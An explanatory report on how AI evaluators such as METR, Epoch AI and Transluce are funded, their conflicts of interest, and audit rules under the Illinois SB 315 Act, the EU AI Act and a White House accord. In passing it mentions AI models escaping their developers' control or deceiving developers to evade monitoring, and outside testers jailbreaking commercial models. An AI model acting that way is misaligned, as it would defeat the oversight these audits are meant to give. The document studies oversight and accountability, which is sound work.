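Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs the mathematics test FrontierMath, lists donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed donations with published amounts. The rest total $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's whole income is lower, because these figures leave out smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size, and income from contracts.

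Without Coefficient Giving, the itemised donations would have averaged about half a million dollars a year. That would have paid for one person at the rate AVERI budgeted, roughly $460,000 a year for each member of staff. Epoch AI is in no immediate danger, since Coefficient Giving's latest grant, of $22.7 million, came in October 2026. But if the grants stopped, Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically or sell far more of its work. It has already done evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and developed FrontierMath with OpenAI, so losing its main charitable donor could make it much more dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

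Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable financial hedge, but it means Epoch AI profits when AI companies do well. Transluce avoids this by banning holdings of such shares.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving grew out of the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors. On the day Anthropic went public in November, the New York Times expected his early investment to be worth billions of dollars, according to an excerpt in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, has supplied much of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which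 supports both METR and Epoch AI.

Suppose a donor owns $2 billion of a company's shares and gives an evaluator $10 million. A report that lowers the share price by 1% costs the donor $20 million, twice the size of the gift. The donor may still want the report published, and may never mention the shares. But the evaluator knows about them, and may hesitate to publish a report that would cost its main supporter so much.

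Moskovitz's public statements are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. According to the New York Times article, he has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. A donor who says this while holding the shares seems unlikely to punish an evaluator for saying the same.

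Some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, a defence that *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) anticipates. The donor no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away when the shares rise, so evaluators that hope for its grants still benefit indirectly from the company's success.

Anthropic has created a similar connection. In October it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% over a baseline. After one such rise, the fund could own 7% of the company, a holding worth 2.1 times its baseline value. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits. METR could not accept such a donation under its rules. Transluce could, but would have to report it as money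 from an AI developer, because Anthropic owns the fund outright.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could easily improve on this by asking every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income whether they have a large holding in a company it is testing, and publishing the answers.

### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

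Bak-Coleman's first essay describes a small network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help start evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examines. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. At least the link between Longview and METR is easy to confirm, because METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

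The essay compares the evaluators to people who assess BP and Shell while living on money from oil investors. Most readers would be suspicious of such people, and the comparison is a fair test of how independence looks to the public. It is less useful for predicting which way the evaluators would lean. Many people who fund or do AI safety work think the companies are building something extremely dangerous, so they may be at least as likely to exaggerate a risk as to hide it. Some critics in Washington seem to worry about exaggeration. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for their ties both to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes.

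As an example of a personal tie, Curi notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer about the investigation, provided nobody was discussing the appointment while it was going on. The investigator should not take part in any further assessment of OpenAI.

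Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such connections, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

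METR did not originally ask to be treated as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR wrote that its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that it had not meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. But METR now has staff inside Anthropic and publishes conclusions that governments may rely on, so it has taken on enough of an auditor's role to make Gyges's comparison reasonable.

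AI companies and safety officials defend the close ties by saying that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating one. This defense has some merit, because a former employee knows which records exist and which explanations to doubt. An evaluator can keep most of that benefit by hiring former employees and having them evaluate only other companies for a few years. Even then, a former OpenAI employee who still owned OpenAI shares would have a financial reason to judge Anthropic harshly.

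### Gaps in AEF-1

People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman read it and published the second essay on 3 December. Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that the checklist covers whether evaluators work for a company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or soon might. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

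One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was correct because the evaluator was not employed there at the time. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own list of disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. But disclosure is a weak remedy here, because a person who hopes to work for Anthropic has an obvious reason not to annoy it. METR would have done better to keep that person off the assessment.

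In a second case, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published report on GPT-4o before co-writing Transluce's mental health evaluation. The evaluation still found that GPT-4o was among the models that most often reinforced delusions or mania. These examples show that the checklist misses relevant facts, but not that anyone changed a finding.

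AEF-1 is also too lenient about control by competitors. Section 2.2 forbids only control by the company being tested, so it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works inside OpenAI, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The forum proposed a better rule in its September letter, which opposes ownership or governance of an evaluator by any frontier AI company.

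The treatment of relatives is similarly narrow. Under a rule like Transluce's, an evaluator whose husband owns $1 million of Anthropic shares can't work on the evaluation, while one whose brother owns $10 million of them only has to report a potential conflict. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 does call for disclosure of all relevant potential conflicts, so an honest evaluator should disclose the brother's shares anyway. But people are bad at judging their own conflicts, and a checklist is useful because it leaves less to their judgment.

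Rules on recent jobs, job offers, close relatives and control by competitors would add perhaps half a page to the standard. It is much harder to write a rule about the hope of future access, since every evaluator that wants to continue its work has that hope. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too friendly with the staff they assess. Rotation would help with that, but if the company chose the replacements, they would still want to please it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on who controls the computing power, data, money and model access, and recommends written terms that last several years. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish an unwelcome report in the first year without losing access for the next two.

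### Other ways to pay evaluators

Every source of money relieves one kind of pressure and brings another.

| Who pays | Pressure it removes | Pressure it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The company under test | The need to look for donors | Fear of losing the client |
| Foundations and wealthy donors | Dependence on the company's fees | The donors' priorities and their AI shares |
| A pooled industry fund | One company's power to stop the money | The industry's shared wish for cheap, lenient tests |
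| Governments | Companies' and donors' financial interests | Political priorities and budget cuts |
| Many small donors | Any one funder's influence | The need for publicity |

Anthropic chose direct payment for its largest deal. On the day the forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators to attack Anthropic's newest models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million METR had raised.

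Accenture could survive losing the contract, because $200 million is about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Losing a client that size would destroy most nonprofits. But Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code, and a bad report could damage a business relationship worth far more than the evaluation fees. This is the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the letter opposes. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or a government, and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

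In a pool, several companies would pay into one fund and someone else would choose the evaluators. Suppose five companies each contribute $20 million a year, and the fund's board gives $25 million to an evaluator testing one of them. If that company leaves in anger, the fund loses 20% of its income, but the board can still pay the evaluator in full by spending less elsewhere. If the company were paying the evaluator directly, the evaluator would lose the whole $25 million. The protection is weaker if all five companies want gentler tests, because they can threaten to leave together. A voluntary pool would also let the most reckless company pay nothing.

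The design of the board matters as much as the contributions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would be simple to run, but a company that gained influence over the clearinghouse would gain influence over every evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, dividing it and choosing qualified evaluators as separate problems, which makes it easier to give the jobs to different people. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, and argues for setting up such institutions before the first disaster.

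Governments already pay for some of this work through the UK institute and the European AI Office. Public money can support tests that no company wants, and ministries don't usually own shares in AI companies. However, Curi reports that the White House would prefer the industry to find ways to police itself, so US evaluators that depended on federal grants might soon lose them. A single agency can also wait until the last evening to extend a contract, as happened with the CVE list. And a company may share less with an evaluator that also advises its regulator, as METR does in Europe.

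Small donations would be the safest funding for an evaluator's independence, but raising enough of them is hard. Transluce would need 110,000 people to give $100 each to reach its $11 million target. Even after the Heartbleed bug caused widespread alarm, OpenSSL received only about $9,000 in a week. An evaluator that depended on public donations would also have much more reason to announce frightening results than dull ones, although a careful finding that a model is safe can be just as valuable.

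A funding pool that companies cannot leave, and whose board they do not control, looks best for routine assessments. Donations are better saved for work like Transluce's search of public web records for rogue agents, which neither an AI company nor a pool run on a fixed schedule would likely have commissioned.

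## Illinois SB 315: making outside audits compulsory

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The audits start in 2028, and each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor will mainly check whether the company followed its own safety plan, rather than whether its model is safe. The European Commission already has the power to test models itself. A White House accord also promises audits, but it is voluntary.

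### Which companies the law covers

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but neither state required an independent check.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

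By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit.

The revenue condition leaves out a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it has much to sell. But the law still applies when a covered company keeps a model to itself. The company's safety plan must deal with internal use, and the company must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from that use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

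### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each covered company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company sets its own danger thresholds, and the plan must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights.

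The audit requirement starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. Each company must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The audit also covers the company's published reports on new models and its compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could matter in a case like Anthropic's August Risk Report, whose public wording METR found less informative than the private estimate behind it. An auditor who read both could ask whether the public version was misleading, although the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

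A company may not make its auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares surely count, so Epoch AI's investments in AI stocks might stop it from auditing some companies. A large consulting contract, like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, is a less clear case.

The state doesn't license auditors. They must be competent, with experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for accounting but are still being developed for frontier AI safety.

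The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. The Act gives no express right to run the model, examine its weights or interview staff. "Materials" more naturally means documents, though an auditor might argue that it includes the model. An audit of documents alone would not reach what Brundage and colleagues call moderate assurance, which also requires interviews and grey-box access.

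Employees who work on safety incidents get some protection when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to the auditor. This is a serious omission, given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR.

### Passing the audit with a dangerous model

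Suppose a company's plan requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The company tests its new model with simple tools, and the model completes 42. The responsible committee approves the release, and the company publishes an accurate summary. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test on the version it released, recorded the score correctly and followed its approval procedure, so the company passes the audit.

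An outside evaluator then spends a month building better tools, and the same model completes 64 tasks. By the company's own standard, the model should have the extra safeguards, but it doesn't. The auditor made no mistake, because the plan required a test and the company ran one. If the plan had required testing with the best available tools, the auditor could have reported a violation.

A company can also fail with a safe model, for instance by changing its plan and not publishing the reason within 30 days.

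The Act fines companies for breaking their own plans, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible. Companies must publish the plan and cover ten required topics, which makes a weak plan easy to criticise but not illegal.

Checking compliance is still useful because some failures never show up in tests of the finished model. For example, if a company promised in its plan to monitor its reinforcement learning runs, an auditor could see from the logs whether it did.

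### What the public sees and what a violation costs

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

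The company may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed, which is more than Anthropic did for the Commons committee. The state's copy is redacted too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. But the Act gives them no clear right to it.

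The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs at least about $1 million. A company could therefore save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, though it would be publicly breaking the law and the next fine could be three times as large. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who carelessly approves a company.

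### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It may evaluate a model when a company's documents aren't enough to establish whether the company is complying, or to investigate a large-scale risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or deeper technical access, including to the source code. It can then restrict the model's sale in Europe or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

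This arrangement is much stronger than Illinois's, because the experts can test the model and don't depend on the company to hire them again. METR and Transluce already advise the Commission's AI Office, so nonprofits could plausibly get some of the work. However, Illinois requires an audit every year, while the Commission doesn't have to evaluate anything, so a model might be on sale for years without an official test.

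The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. As MINT Research notes, signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. These evaluators test the model itself, but the company chooses them. It can also go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and finds nobody qualified. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

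### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

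*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. But the accord has the advantage of starting a year before the Illinois audits, and it suggests that its steps might later become law.

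The Illinois Act lets a company follow federal rules instead if the state finds them equivalent, but those rules would have to require independent audits. A voluntary accord requires nothing, so it almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed binding rules in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The rules would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law like this could give METR a right to the access it now has only because Anthropic allows it.

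| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders examine | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Binding; audits from January 2028 | Compliance with the company's own plan | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | The model, if the Commission chooses | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | The model | None of its own |
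| White House accord | Voluntary | The company's internal controls | None stated |
| Amodei's proposals | Not law | The model and the company's work | Government could block training |

### Testing a model without permission

None of these rules gives outsiders a right to test a model unless the company or a government has chosen them. Users of a commercial model agree to terms that commonly forbid bypassing its safeguards, and a tester looking for jailbreaks may have to break those terms. The company can then close the account, which may end a project even if nobody sues. The artist Reid Southen lost several Midjourney accounts after showing that the image generator could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films.

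The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not violate the Act by searching it for an improper purpose. Breaking a chatbot's terms is therefore probably not a crime in itself. Someone who opens a new account under another name after a ban faces a greater risk, because the company has clearly withdrawn permission.

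Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

It is also unsettled whether jailbreaking violates section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption for AI testing. The Office refused in 2024, mainly because it thought their difficulties came from companies' control of their own services rather than from section 1201. That reasoning gave researchers some reassurance about the law but did not protect them from account bans.

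### Safe harbours for outside testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue people or shut down their accounts if they test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The proposal avoids a weakness of many company-run access programmes, which let the company choose only friendly researchers.

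A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also recommended standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to send one report to every company affected, since a jailbreak found in one model often works on others.

Companies and institutions have adopted parts of this, for example through the FLARE-AI reporting tool and Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules, but the promise covers only evaluators the company has already accepted.

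The Illinois Act contains no safe harbour, but it requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Transluce could have used this channel for some findings, but officials don't have to review the public's reports, only the companies'.

### What compulsory audits would do to nonprofits

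The best argument that the bill would help nonprofits is that a company could no longer refuse an audit. It could replace an auditor it disliked, but would have to give the next one the same access to documents. Few organisations have people who understand frontier AI safety, so METR or Apollo Research could sell or offer their expertise. Nonprofits could also learn a lot from the published reports, even with redactions, and criticise weak audits by name.

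The income might be modest. If ten companies each paid $1.5 million a year, the whole market would be worth $15 million a year, about a fifth of what donors committed to METR in six months. METR couldn't take any of it under its current rules. The Act permits payment but doesn't require it, so METR could work unpaid, but its donors would then be subsidising a service that rich companies must buy by law.

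Large consultancies have better prospects. They routinely check records against written procedures, can send dozens of people at short notice, and can meet the expertise requirement by hiring specialists on contract. A company that chooses its own auditor also has a reason to prefer one that hopes to sell it other services. MINT Research reports that Brundage, whose group AVERI endorsed the bill, has warned that auditing could drift towards companies' money and weak standards, citing financial auditing as the precedent. A company might also end a voluntary arrangement with a nonprofit on the grounds that it already has an auditor.

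Consultancies will probably get most of the Illinois audits. That could be acceptable if they do the routine checking and nonprofits keep testing models and investigating incidents. It would be bad if donors concluded that the law had solved the problem and stopped funding the nonprofits' work.

Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. Illinois will already be charging each covered company a share of the state's cost of running the law. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. From January 2029, the state must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends, and it could propose this rule there.

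### Whether the law supports open tools

The Act doesn't require anyone to use, publish or pay for open-source tools, and an auditor can work entirely with private software. Its closest provision requires companies to publish their risk-assessment summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". If a summary included a score on a public hacking test, an outsider could extract the score automatically, rerun the test with Inspect and compare the results. But companies only have to publish a summary, which may leave out the settings needed to repeat the test.

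Open tools could also benefit because the Act requires each company to explain how its plan incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If enough evaluators agreed that a serious result needs published scoring code, an auditor could ask why a company's plan ignored that practice. However, the companies are part of the industry that would have to agree, and the Act provides no money for the people who would maintain the code.
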